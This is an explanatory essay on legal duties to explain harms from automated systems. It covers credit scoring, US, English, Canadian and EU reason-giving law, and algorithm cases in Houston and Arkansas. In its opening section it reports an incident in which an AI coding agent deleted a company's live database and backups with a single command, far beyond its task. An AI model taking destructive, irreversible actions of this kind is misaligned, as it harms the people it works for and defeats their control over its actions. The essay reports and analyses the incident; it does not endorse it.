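# What explanation duties mean when an automated system harms someone

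## What counts as explaining a harm done by an automated system

An explanation duty is a legal obligation to tell an affected person, a court or a regulator why an outcome occurred. In many legal systems, public officials have long had to give reasons when they refuse a licence or withdraw a benefit. Legislatures have since extended such duties to private firms and to outcomes that software produces with little or no human involvement, but coverage is uneven. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the United States has no general right to an explanation, although federal credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for turning an applicant down. In the European Union, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". India has no equivalent right.

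"Explanation" is an imprecise word for a legal duty, because people can use it in good faith to mean different things. If a loan is refused, an engineer asked to explain the decision may describe the model, the lender may defend the refusal, and the applicant may only want to know where to complain.

### Two cases and the machinery behind them

Two invented cases help distinguish the meanings. In Case A, a lender uses a model to score applicants and lends only to those who score 35 or more. The lender refuses a loan to an applicant who scores 20. This is an adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, reduces or removes something a person sought or had.

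In Case B, a firm tells an AI agent to tidy a database, and the agent deletes the firm's customer records. Something very similar has happened. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Jer Crane, founder of the small software company PocketOS, said a coding agent deleted its live database and backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to the company's cloud host. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports a 30-hour outage and lists reservations and customer records among the losses.

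The scoring model in Case A is a formula that turns facts about a person into a number. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), described this kind of scoring in a judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which assigns a person to a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the others did. A computer can fit such a formula to records of past loans, so nobody needs to write it by hand. The computer adjusts numbers called weights until the scores track who repaid.

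Some of these models are easy to read. In a simple points model each fact has one weight, so if a missed payment lowers the score by 15 points, one missed payment accounts for the whole gap between 20 and 35. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, counts logistic regression, a standard statistical method, among the models that a trained person can follow. Neural networks are harder to read because they process the facts through many layers of arithmetic, each using the results of the one before, so the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. Anyone with access can print out every weight, but a weight from the middle of the network corresponds to nothing a loan officer would recognise. Even the developers of such models struggle to interpret them, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes. Interpretability is research that tries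 to describe this internal computation in terms people understand.

A language model, the central component in Case B, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, it produces a continuation piece by piece. An AI agent is a language model with software tools attached. A program around the model reads its output, runs any command it finds there, feeds the result back to the model and repeats, often for many steps. When an agent "deletes" a record, the model has written a command and the program has run it.

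The transcript is the stored record of what the model received, wrote and did. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a full transcript contains the prompts, any outside material such as web pages, the working that the model wrote before acting (its chain of thought), and its final actions. An investigator may also need the inputs and outputs of the agent's other parts, such as filters.

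### Four things called an explanation

Suppose the applicant in Case A writes to the lender and asks why.

A cause is a factor without which the outcome would have been different or less likely. In a letter about causes, the explanation might be that the applicant would have scored 38 without the unpaid phone bill on the file. That cause may not justify the outcome, because the bill could belong to a stranger with the same name.

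In a letter of justification, the lender might instead say that the applicant's debts are high for their income, and that people in that position often fail to repay. The lender offers this as a reason that justifies the decision. It could be true, and good enough to support a refusal, even if the debts had no effect on the score. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) similarly defines a justification as showing why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government taxing sugary drinks. Lower child obesity may be a good reason for the tax, even though the government imposed it because some ministers had money in a firm making low-sugar alternatives. Conversely, Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful explains why he killed her, but nothing justifies the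 killing.

A letter about the system in general would describe a statistical model that compares applicants with past borrowers. That description would apply to every applicant and would not explain the 20. The credit agency SCHUFA sent a similar reply to a woman who asked about her data after failing to get a loan. It told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose the factors behind the score or their weighting.

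Finally, a letter about responsibility might name the lender's credit department, the company that built the model and the team that will review the refusal. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists "responsibility" as a separate type of explanation from "rationale", which covers the reasons for an outcome. Sometimes the law assigns responsibility without requiring any other explanation. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that under American product liability law, a person injured by a poor design can recover damages without any inquiry into how the manufacturer chose it.

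The same distinctions apply in Case B. The cause may be a password that gave the agent more access than the job needed, and there may be no justification to offer. A description of how agents work will apply equally to thousands of runs in which nothing went wrong, and the firm's contracts may already determine who pays.

Legal writers disagree about how causes and justifications are related. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, and calls the two together reason-giving. Górski argues that a borrower's right to an explanation should include a legal justification, because a purely technical account can give the borrower formulas and weights without showing how they apply to the borrower's own situation. An applicant who learns that a phone bill lowered their score by 18 points still does not know whether the lender was entitled to count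 it. But a lender can easily write a justification after the event, and if that alone satisfied the law, the lender would never have to find out what its model did.

### The six parts of a duty

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If we add a trigger and a standard of truth to this definition, we get six things that any explanation duty must specify: what triggers it, who owes it, to whom, what the explanation must contain, how true and checkable the explanation must be, and what happens if the duty is not met.

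Explanations take time and effort, so no legal system demands one for everything. Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that when people do demand one, three conditions hold: the decision affected someone other than the person who made it, there is some value in knowing whether it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect an error. American credit law does not require the third condition, so the applicant in Case A can ask for reasons simply because the lender said no. Case B involves no refusal, and the firm will probably have to allege wrongdoing in a lawsuit before anyone owes it an explanation.

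The duty to explain has to fall on someone other than the AI system. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that AI systems do not currently count as legal persons that can bear duties, and caution that words such as "reason" and "act" can make these systems sound like people. That leaves the provider, which builds or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it on or for other people. The lender in Case A and the firm in Case B are both deployers. Placing the duty only on deployers would be awkward, because the firm would have to explain the loss to its own customers but would not be entitled to an explanation from anyone else.

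Who receives an explanation matters because recipients have different powers. An applicant can read a letter and object to it, while a court can order a party to produce documents and can hear witnesses under oath. Bovens's forum must be able to question and judge. A refused applicant can do little of either, so a duty to explain only to the applicant depends on the backing of a court or regulator.

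A legislator has to choose which of the four senses an explanation duty requires, and the drafting does not always make that choice clear. The EU's AI Act, in a provision that Górski quotes, gives some people affected by high-risk systems a right to an account of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Those elements could be causes or reasons.

An explanation should also be faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the output rather than only sounding plausible. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe people as notoriously inaccurate when they account for their decisions afterwards. An unfaithful explanation may be an after-the-fact rationalisation, which is a justification made up after a decision that played no part in reaching it, or a pretext, which is a stated reason that conceals the real one. A reader cannot detect either from the letter alone.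 Detection requires outside evidence, such as the stored inputs, the exact version of the model or the transcript, so a duty to explain truthfully has little force without a duty to keep records.

Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from giving out information voluntarily. The sanction for failing to explain might be a fine, an order to decide again, or defeat in a lawsuit. It is harder to say what should happen when a party has looked for an explanation and honestly cannot find one, such as whether a lender that cannot explain a score of 20 has to grant the loan.

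### Who is asking

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) lists three uses people have for an explanation of an automated decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to change their behaviour to get a better result next time. Each use requires different facts. To contest the refusal, the applicant in Case A needs to know that the phone bill was on the file. To get a better result next year, the applicant needs to know what they can change and how many points it is worth. The firm in Case B wants its records back first, and then compensation.

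A court wants to know whether someone broke a legal duty and whether the breach made a difference. Doshi-Velez and colleagues hold that a useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing one factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. The second question is close to an ordinary legal test of causation, and the third is often where a discrimination claim starts.

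Regulators look for patterns across many cases, because one odd refusal may be a clerical error, but ten thousand refusals that fall mostly on one ethnic group are a matter for enforcement. Górski distinguishes local explanations, which concern one person's result, from global ones, which describe, for example, how much weight the system gives to income across all applicants. The applicant mostly needs a local explanation, while the regulator mostly needs a global one.

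Other operators of the agent in Case B have a more urgent interest, because they need to know whether it could delete their records and which setting to change. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Supply Chains* that a flaw in one widely used model can spread to countless products that depend on it. These operators need to learn the causes quickly, but the company that knows them may have lawyers advising it to keep quiet.

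### Where the evidence is

The party that owes the explanation often does not hold the evidence for it. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, trace this to how firms now assemble automated decisions from models, data feeds, business rules and human checks that may belong to several organisations.

Case A takes this form if the lender buys its scores from outside, as the bank in the SCHUFA case did. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The bank made the refusal, but the CJEU observed that a bank in that position generally does not have the information the applicant is entitled to. SCHUFA had that information but maintained that its customers made the actual decisions. The CJEU resolved this by treating the score itself as the decision wherever the lender draws strongly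 on it, which put the duty to explain on the company that had the information.

That solution suits two companies with one number passing between them, but most chains are more complicated. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a firm may be unaware of risks that its suppliers built in. The suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality, or they may not know about the risks themselves. The risk may also arise only when two suppliers' components interact, and become apparent only in use. A disclosure rule would help with the first problem but do little about the other two. In hiring, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), employers carry the legal liability for discriminatory screening but often cannot see the training data, weights or design of the screening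 tool, and the vendor may lack the demographic data to test it properly.

With language models, each organisation in the chain can also add its own standing instructions. *Position is Power* (2025) finds that deployers and users will often be unaware of instructions that others have added, even though these can change the model's behaviour significantly. Jankov and Piernot note that company logs often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved and the thresholds it applied. If the provider has since replaced the model, nobody may be able to say which configuration produced the contested result.

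Hopkins and colleagues studied how accurate an explanation remains when every supplier cooperates and passes one down the line. They took a common type of explanation that approximates a model near one person's data with a straight-line rule for how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Each company estimates the rule for its own model, with some error, and the last company combines the estimates using the chain rule from calculus. For a single line of *d* models, they proved an upper limit on the expected squared error of the combined explanation. The limit is the error at the top of the chain multiplied by a constant to the power *d* − 1, plus a further term. If the constant is above 1, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. They also showed that the limit is tight, so the error can get that large.

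They then simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data and compared the combined explanations to ones computed with access to the whole chain. Agreement fell as the chains grew longer and wider. A person who followed the combined explanation also had to change more about themselves to reverse the outcome. Results from such a simple simulation can't be used to estimate the size of the effect at a real lender, but they show how an applicant could receive a letter that every supplier had prepared in good faith and still spend a year fixing the wrong thing. The last company could avoid the problem by querying its suppliers' models directly, but each explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, and suppliers charge for them.

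In Case B the evidence may be spread across four organisations. PocketOS used Cursor, a coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and sent its command to the cloud company Railway. In such an arrangement, the firm knows what it asked for. The agent's maker holds its own instructions to the model and probably the fullest transcript, the model's provider holds the weights, and the host should have a record of the delete command and the permissions that allowed it. A court could name any one of the four as the party that must explain, as the CJEU did with SCHUFA, but that party would still have to get the other three to share their evidence.

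## How administrative law makes officials give reasons

Administrative law, which governs public agencies, avoids much of the trouble with scattered evidence by placing the duty to explain a decision on one party, the agency that made it. A court judges the decision by that explanation and by the documents the agency had at the time. Judges developed these rules for human officials. The central American rule comes from a dispute over shares in a utility company, which reached the US Supreme Court twice.

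### The Chenery litigation

A 1935 law required Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, to get approval from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before reorganising. Between 1937 and 1940, while the SEC was considering the company's plans, C. T. Chenery and other managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000. The final plan would convert those shares into common stock in a new company, giving them a book value of about $1.16 million. The managers admitted that they wanted to protect their interests in the company.

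In September 1941 the SEC approved an amended plan under which the managers had to surrender the preferred shares they had bought during the reorganisation at cost plus 4 per cent interest, while the other preferred shareholders received new stock. The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price. Its stated reason was that past court decisions about trustees barred managers from trading in their company's shares during a reorganisation, however honestly they did it.

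The court decisions established no such rule, and the SEC had conceded this by the time the case reached the Supreme Court as *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Its lawyers offered a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that the SEC knew from long experience how much this could harm other investors. The Court thought the SEC might well be entitled to restrict trading on that ground. But the SEC had not relied on it in 1941, and the Court held that it must judge the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

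This rule is stricter than the one for lower courts. An appeal court affirms a lower court's correct result even if the reason given was wrong, because the appeal court could have supplied the right reason itself. But whether managers may trade during a reorganisation is a policy question that Congress had given to the SEC, so judges who supplied the missing reason would have been making the SEC's decision for it. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that courts also uphold Acts of Congress on grounds that Congress never stated. He says the rule differs for agencies because they use power delegated by the legislature, and argues that the delegation is valid only if the agency has to state its grounds for using that power.

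The Court therefore sent the decision back to the SEC, a step called a remand. Three justices dissented, including Hugo Black, who thought the SEC's reasons were already clear and that the Court was only requiring it "to use more words".

Later events partly confirmed his view. The managers asked the SEC to treat their shares like everyone else's, and in February 1945 it refused again, this time relying on its own experience and on the 1935 law. Managers in a reorganisation can influence the share price through dividends and accounting, can amend the plan when they like, and may learn early how the SEC is likely to react. The SEC made no exception for managers who had acted in good faith, partly because it is hard to find out what they were thinking.

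In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order, so the managers lost their profit even though they had won the 1943 case about the SEC's reasons. Frank Murphy, one of the 1943 dissenters, wrote the opinion, and Felix Frankfurter, who had written the 1943 opinion, joined Robert Jackson's dissent. Jackson complained that the order, the evidence and the legislation were all the same as before. He also mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem that the SEC had never met.

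### How a court tests an explanation

American courts now apply this rule together with the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires them to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under the Act, an agency must briefly state its grounds when it denies a written application, and give a concise statement of basis and purpose when it makes a rule through public consultation. In practice, the duty to give reasons extends beyond those provisions, because an agency that cannot show a court why it acted risks losing the case.

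A court first decides which explanation to review. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended DACA, a programme that gave some 700,000 people who had arrived in the country as children a renewable two-year protection from deportation. Acting Secretary Elaine Duke gave one reason, that the programme was unlawful. A trial court found the decision inadequately explained and gave the department a chance to say more. Nine months after the original decision, Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memorandum with further reasons, including that she preferred to leave the matter to Congress and wanted to send a message of firm enforcement.

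In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to consider Nielsen's new policy reasons for Duke's decision. An agency whose explanation has failed can elaborate on its original reasons or make a new decision. A new decision can rest on any reasons, but the agency must follow the procedure for making one. Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place, so she could only elaborate. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule should bar reasons invented by lawyers in court, but not reasons given by the head of an agency. The majority answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". On Duke's memorandum alone, the decision failed because she had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the benefits attached to it, or asked how far people had come to rely on the programme.

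The court also needs the agency's papers, known as the record. In 1969 the Secretary of Transportation gave final approval to a highway through Overton Park in Memphis. The road would destroy 26 of the park's 342 acres. Federal law prohibited him from funding a road through a park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. He published no findings and did not say why he thought no such alternative existed. When local residents and conservation groups sued, the government produced sworn statements written for the lawsuit, and the lower courts relied on them.

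In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court called the affidavits filed in the litigation after-the-fact rationalisations. It sent the case back for review on the full record that the Secretary of Transportation had before him when he decided. No statute required him to write formal findings, so their absence alone did not invalidate the decision. But the trial court could ask for an explanation if the record did not show what he had considered.

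The court then compares the explanation with the record. The usual test comes from *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), a case about car safety. In 1977 the government had ordered manufacturers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and the road safety agency estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The agency expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of them, mostly belts that people could detach and leave detached. The agency concluded that it could no longer count on much benefit from a requirement that would cost about $1 billion, and cancelled it.

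The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A decision will normally fail if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignored an important aspect of the problem. The same is true if the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence, or is too implausible to be attributed to a difference of view or to expertise.

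The agency had given good reasons to doubt detachable belts, but it then cancelled the airbag option as well, without one sentence on whether to require airbags alone. The manufacturers' lawyers suggested reasons for rejecting that idea, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but under Chenery these came too late. The agency had also overlooked people's tendency to leave things as they are. An automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, so at least some occasional belt-wearers would probably wear one more often.

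Under this test, judges may not substitute their own view for the agency's, and they will accept an unclear explanation if they can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. An agency can act despite serious uncertainty if it explains what evidence there is and why it did not look for more. Four justices thought the agency had met this standard on detachable belts, though they agreed that it had to explain its silence on airbags.

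Unlike the remand in Chenery, this one led to a different result. According to a later U.S. Department of Justice brief, the Secretary of Transportation adopted a new standard requiring automatic protection in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986. The test is still in force, and The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) urges the Supreme Court to keep applying a strong version of it.

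### What the court does not examine

These steps don't show a court what actually moved the official. In *Overton Park*, the Supreme Court said that judges should usually avoid inquiring into decision-makers' mental processes. If an agency made findings at the time, a challenger needs "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before questioning the officials. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, assuming that officials did their work properly until someone shows otherwise. Challengers sometimes overcome these obstacles, as in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), where the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for a census question as contrived.

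Suppose the lender in Case A were a public agency, and an officer refused the application out of personal dislike. That same day, the officer wrote that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and the file supports this. A court would probably uphold the refusal, because the stated reason is relevant, fits the record and was given when the decision was made. Now suppose the officer refused the application because of the debts, but the refusal letter mentioned only a missing form, and the agency's lawyers first raised the debts in court a year later. The court would ignore the debts, even though they were the real reason for the refusal.

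The rule on timing therefore only partly guards against unfaithful explanations. It stops an agency from fitting its reasons to the challenger's arguments, but it doesn't stop an official from writing a rationalisation an hour after making up their mind. The court demands a justification and checks it against evidence, but it rarely establishes what caused the decision.

### England, Canada and the European Union

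English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Many statutes impose one for particular decisions, and courts add one where fairness requires it. The leading case, *Doody* (1993), concerned four men serving mandatory life sentences. The Home Secretary, the minister then responsible for prisons, decided the minimum period each would serve for punishment and deterrence. He consulted judges first but did not tell the prisoners what the judges had recommended or why he had departed from it.

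The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he had to tell them both. Lord Mustill reasoned that people usually cannot make worthwhile representations without knowing what may count against them, so fairness often requires telling them "the gist of the case" they have to answer. On this reasoning, what a prisoner must be told depends on what he needs to know in order to reply.

*South Bucks v Porter* (2004) settled how detailed reasons must be under English law. A planning inspector had allowed a Romani woman in poor health to keep her mobile home on protected land, and the local council argued that his reasons were inadequate. The House of Lords disagreed and restored the permission. Lord Brown held that reasons must be intelligible and must let the reader understand why the decision was made and what the decision-maker concluded on the main disputed issues. They can be brief and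 need not mention every consideration. A challenger must also show that the inadequate reasons substantially prejudiced them.

An English court that finds the reasons inadequate can quash the decision and send it back, or sometimes just order better reasons. Since 2015, however, a statute has required judges in most judicial review cases to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error, so a judge may have to predict what the official would have decided. Under Chenery, by contrast, an American court generally lets the agency decide whether it would reach the same result on better grounds.

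In Canada, *Baker* (1999) established that fairness sometimes requires written reasons, particularly where a decision matters greatly to the person. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen with four Canadian-born children, had asked to stay in the country on humanitarian grounds. The refusal letter gave no reasons, but when her lawyer asked for them, the department sent a junior officer's working notes. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted the notes as the reasons. It then set aside the decision and sent the application to a different officer, because the first officer had dwelt on her mental illness and the number of her children in a way that suggested bias, and had paid too little attention to what deportation would do to the children. Notes like these are much closer to an official's real thinking than a letter drafted for the file, and Baker might well have lost if the department had sent a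 careful letter instead.

*Vavilov* (2019) set Canada's current test for the quality of officials' reasons. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies, and an official cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives. The Supreme Court held that judges should start with the official's reasons and ask whether they show coherent reasoning that the facts and the law can support. The more severe the consequences for the individual, the fuller the explanation must be. An official who owes reasons must use them to justify the outcome, even if someone else could have justified it.

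Canadian courts usually send the matter back to the official, but they may decline to do so where only one result is possible. In *Vavilov*, the Court declined to send the matter back, so Vavilov kept his citizenship without the official having to decide again.

EU law imposes the broadest duty of the four. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts of the EU to state their reasons, which covers legislation as well as individual decisions. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a duty to give reasons for administrative decisions in the right to good administration. Both provisions bind the EU's own institutions and agencies, although the CJEU has imposed similar duties on national authorities when they apply EU law.

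The CJEU set out how much detail a statement of reasons needs in *Commission v Sytraval* (1998). The statement must be clear enough for the people affected to understand the institution's reasoning and for judges to review it, but it need not cover every point of fact and law. Whether the reasons are correct is a separate question. Judges can annul a measure for missing or inadequate reasons, and can raise the defect even if no party does. An institution normally has to give its reasons with the decision, and cannot make up for giving none by explaining itself for the first time in court. After an annulment, it may be able to adopt the same measure again with proper reasons, as the SEC did.

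### Secret scores in Houston

All of these systems rest on the assumption that an agency knows its own reasons. The Houston school district did not fully know its reasons, because some of them were scores it had bought from a software company.

From 2011 the district rated its teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which are supposed to measure how much a teacher contributes to pupils' progress in standardised tests. The company SAS calculated them by comparing the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average. The score, divided by a measure of its statistical uncertainty, determined which of five bands a teacher was placed in, and a result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest band. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

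In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' union and nine teachers sued the district. A federal trial court in Texas applied the constitutional rule that a state may not take a person's property without due process of law. A teacher's contractual right to continued employment counts as property under this rule. Earlier cases required a school dismissing a teacher to explain the cause in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it.

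The evidence supported the teachers' claim that they could not check their scores for errors. SAS treated its method and code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district. The district did not check the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access than any teacher would get. A data-entry mistake or a bug in the code could make a score wrong, but the district had told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual result. Doing so would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might also have changed everyone else's score.

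Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The laboratory's methods were not secret and the controllers could question its director, but the samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. The appeal court held that this denied them due process. Smith found that the teachers were in the same position. The district had given them general descriptions of the scoring method, much as SCHUFA did for the woman who asked about her credit score, but a teacher could not use these to check a particular score.

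The district also argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith did not believe an officer could freely disregard the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

The judge wrote that if a public agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. A district in that position can either use a method it can disclose or not use the scores to dismiss people.

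The ruling concerned only whether teachers could check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly. Smith separately considered whether the scores measured good teaching, and the teachers lost on that question. They argued that the scores were biased and volatile, but the Constitution requires only a rational link to a legitimate goal, and Smith held that this standard lets governments use "blunt tools". He also rejected their claims that the system was too vague and that it denied them equal protection.

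The ruling was also not a final judgment. Smith had refused to let the district win the due process claim without a trial, and the trial never took place. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the two sides settled that October. According to the AFT, a national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 towards legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

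A borrower could not use this argument against the lender in Case A. The due process clause binds public bodies, so a private firm that uses an equally secret score owes an explanation only if some other law requires one.

### Home care hours in Arkansas

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home help with tasks such as dressing and bathing disabled people would receive through Medicaid, the public health programme. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials had approved its new care programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool to allocate hours.

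Seven recipients sued in January 2017. They alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent and left them without enough care, according to a summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Their legal claim was about how the department had adopted the system. The trial judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily barred the department from applying the rule, and the state's Supreme Court affirmed his order that November.

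In May 2018 Griffen ruled that the department had not given adequate public notice before it began using the algorithm. The Associated Press (2018) put the number of people affected at about 8,000. Griffen banned the algorithm until the department properly adopted a rule for it. The department responded within days with an emergency rule that would have let it keep using the algorithm without public notice. The Associated Press reported the following month that Griffen had suspended that rule and held the department in contempt of court.

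A federal official told the state that it could not go back to letting nurses allocate hours at their discretion, because the federal government would not approve a "subjective methodology", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. In April 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt order. Two dissenting justices thought the department had used the emergency rule to get around the judge, the newspaper reported.

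The courts in the Arkansas and Houston cases enforced different duties, though people often discuss the cases together. Public notice lets disability groups and care providers see a formula in advance and object to it. A recipient would not learn from it which assessment answer had cut their care by ten hours a week, and the department could have complied fully with Griffen's order without being able to identify that answer. Recipients challenged the individual notices of their cuts in separate federal litigation.

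### Reasons drafted by a language model

Unlike the Houston and Arkansas algorithms, which produced numbers, a language model can also write the justification for a decision. This puts more strain on a legal system that judges decisions by their written reasons. *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, discusses a plan from DOGE, a cost-cutting body in the second Trump administration, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal. The paper also cites reports that officials at the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft proposed rules.

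Ascher and Lewis apply *State Farm* directly to language models. A model that invents facts may produce an explanation that contradicts the evidence, and one that loses track of a long record may miss an important aspect of the problem. Courts already require agencies that rely on mathematical models to explain the models' assumptions and defend the method. Ascher and Lewis infer that an agency using a language model would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it considers the results reliable.

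They also argue that the law requires people to do the deliberating, so an official who merely approves a model's output has not made a reasoned decision. This requirement is harder to enforce, because a model's draft that is accurate and covers the important points may look no different from a document that officials spent months on. The presumption of regularity and courts' reluctance to question decision-makers make it hard for a challenger to find out how much thought officials gave it. Evidence such as a 12-minute review limit would help, but the challenger has to obtain it first.

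In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a Canadian work permit complained that the immigration department had used a processing tool called Chinook, which he described as artificial intelligence. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision. It added that under *Vavilov* it had to judge whether the decision was reasonable based on the reasons and the record, whether or not AI had played a part.

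## What giving reasons is meant to achieve and how it fails

Legal systems make officials give reasons mainly to discipline the officials, let someone else check and correct their decisions, show respect for the people affected, and make people readier to accept the result. A legislature that makes a private lender explain a refusal presumably hopes for the same benefits. Each purpose has a characteristic failure, and for most there is evidence of how it happens.

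### Discipline

In his 1995 article "Giving Reasons", the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the best-known account of how giving reasons constrains a decision-maker. He argued that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. Suppose the lender in Case A refuses the applicant "because your debts exceed 40 per cent of your income". That reason applies to everyone above that threshold, so the lender has committed itself to refusing them too, unless it can point to a relevant difference. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant therefore has to find a reason they would also apply to applicants they like.

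Schauer recognised that this commitment has a drawback, since nobody can foresee every case a reason will cover. That is one argument for letting some decision-makers, such as juries, give no reasons.

The commitment is also easy to avoid. A lender that refuses someone "having regard to all the circumstances" has committed itself to almost nothing. Even a specific reason binds the lender only if somebody compares cases, and an applicant who sees only their own refusal letter can't tell whether the lender approved someone else with the same debts.

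A deeper problem is that people often decide and then look for reasons, sincerely believing that those reasons moved them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own choices much as an onlooker would, by working out what would plausibly have caused them. Other psychologists objected that people do have some access to their own reasoning, and that researchers should investigate when they have it.

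Judges show a similar pattern. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect, while the rates at which the judges affirmed the decision for the two defendants differed by 45 per cent. The size of that difference is uncertain because the sample was small. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics, so a higher court could not have detected the difference from those reasons. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges may use various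 legal techniques to justify a result that an improper factor had influenced.

Having to give reasons can still be useful. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability in 1999 and found that it improves judgement only under fairly narrow conditions. As Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017), people need to know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they tend to adopt them. If they have already committed themselves, like an official who writes a refusal letter after making up their mind, they put their effort into defending what they did.

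Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested the effect of timing on Chinese judges. In one case, described in an earlier version of the study, a woman used her car to chase three robbers and hit their motorcycle, fatally injuring one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had gone beyond lawful self-defence. Some also read that she was a corrupt official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which was irrelevant to the question.

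Judges who decided straight away gave the defendant an average sentence of 2.04 years if they had read about the bribe and 0.74 years if they had not. Among judges who had to write their reasons first, the averages were 0.96 and 0.62. The groups were small, and in this version the narrowing of the gap was only marginally significant. Making judges wait a minute before deciding had a similar effect, so Liu suggests that writing helps mainly because it forces people to deliberate. The published study also found that the bias was reinforced when judges left the writing of reasons to someone else, as many do with their clerks.

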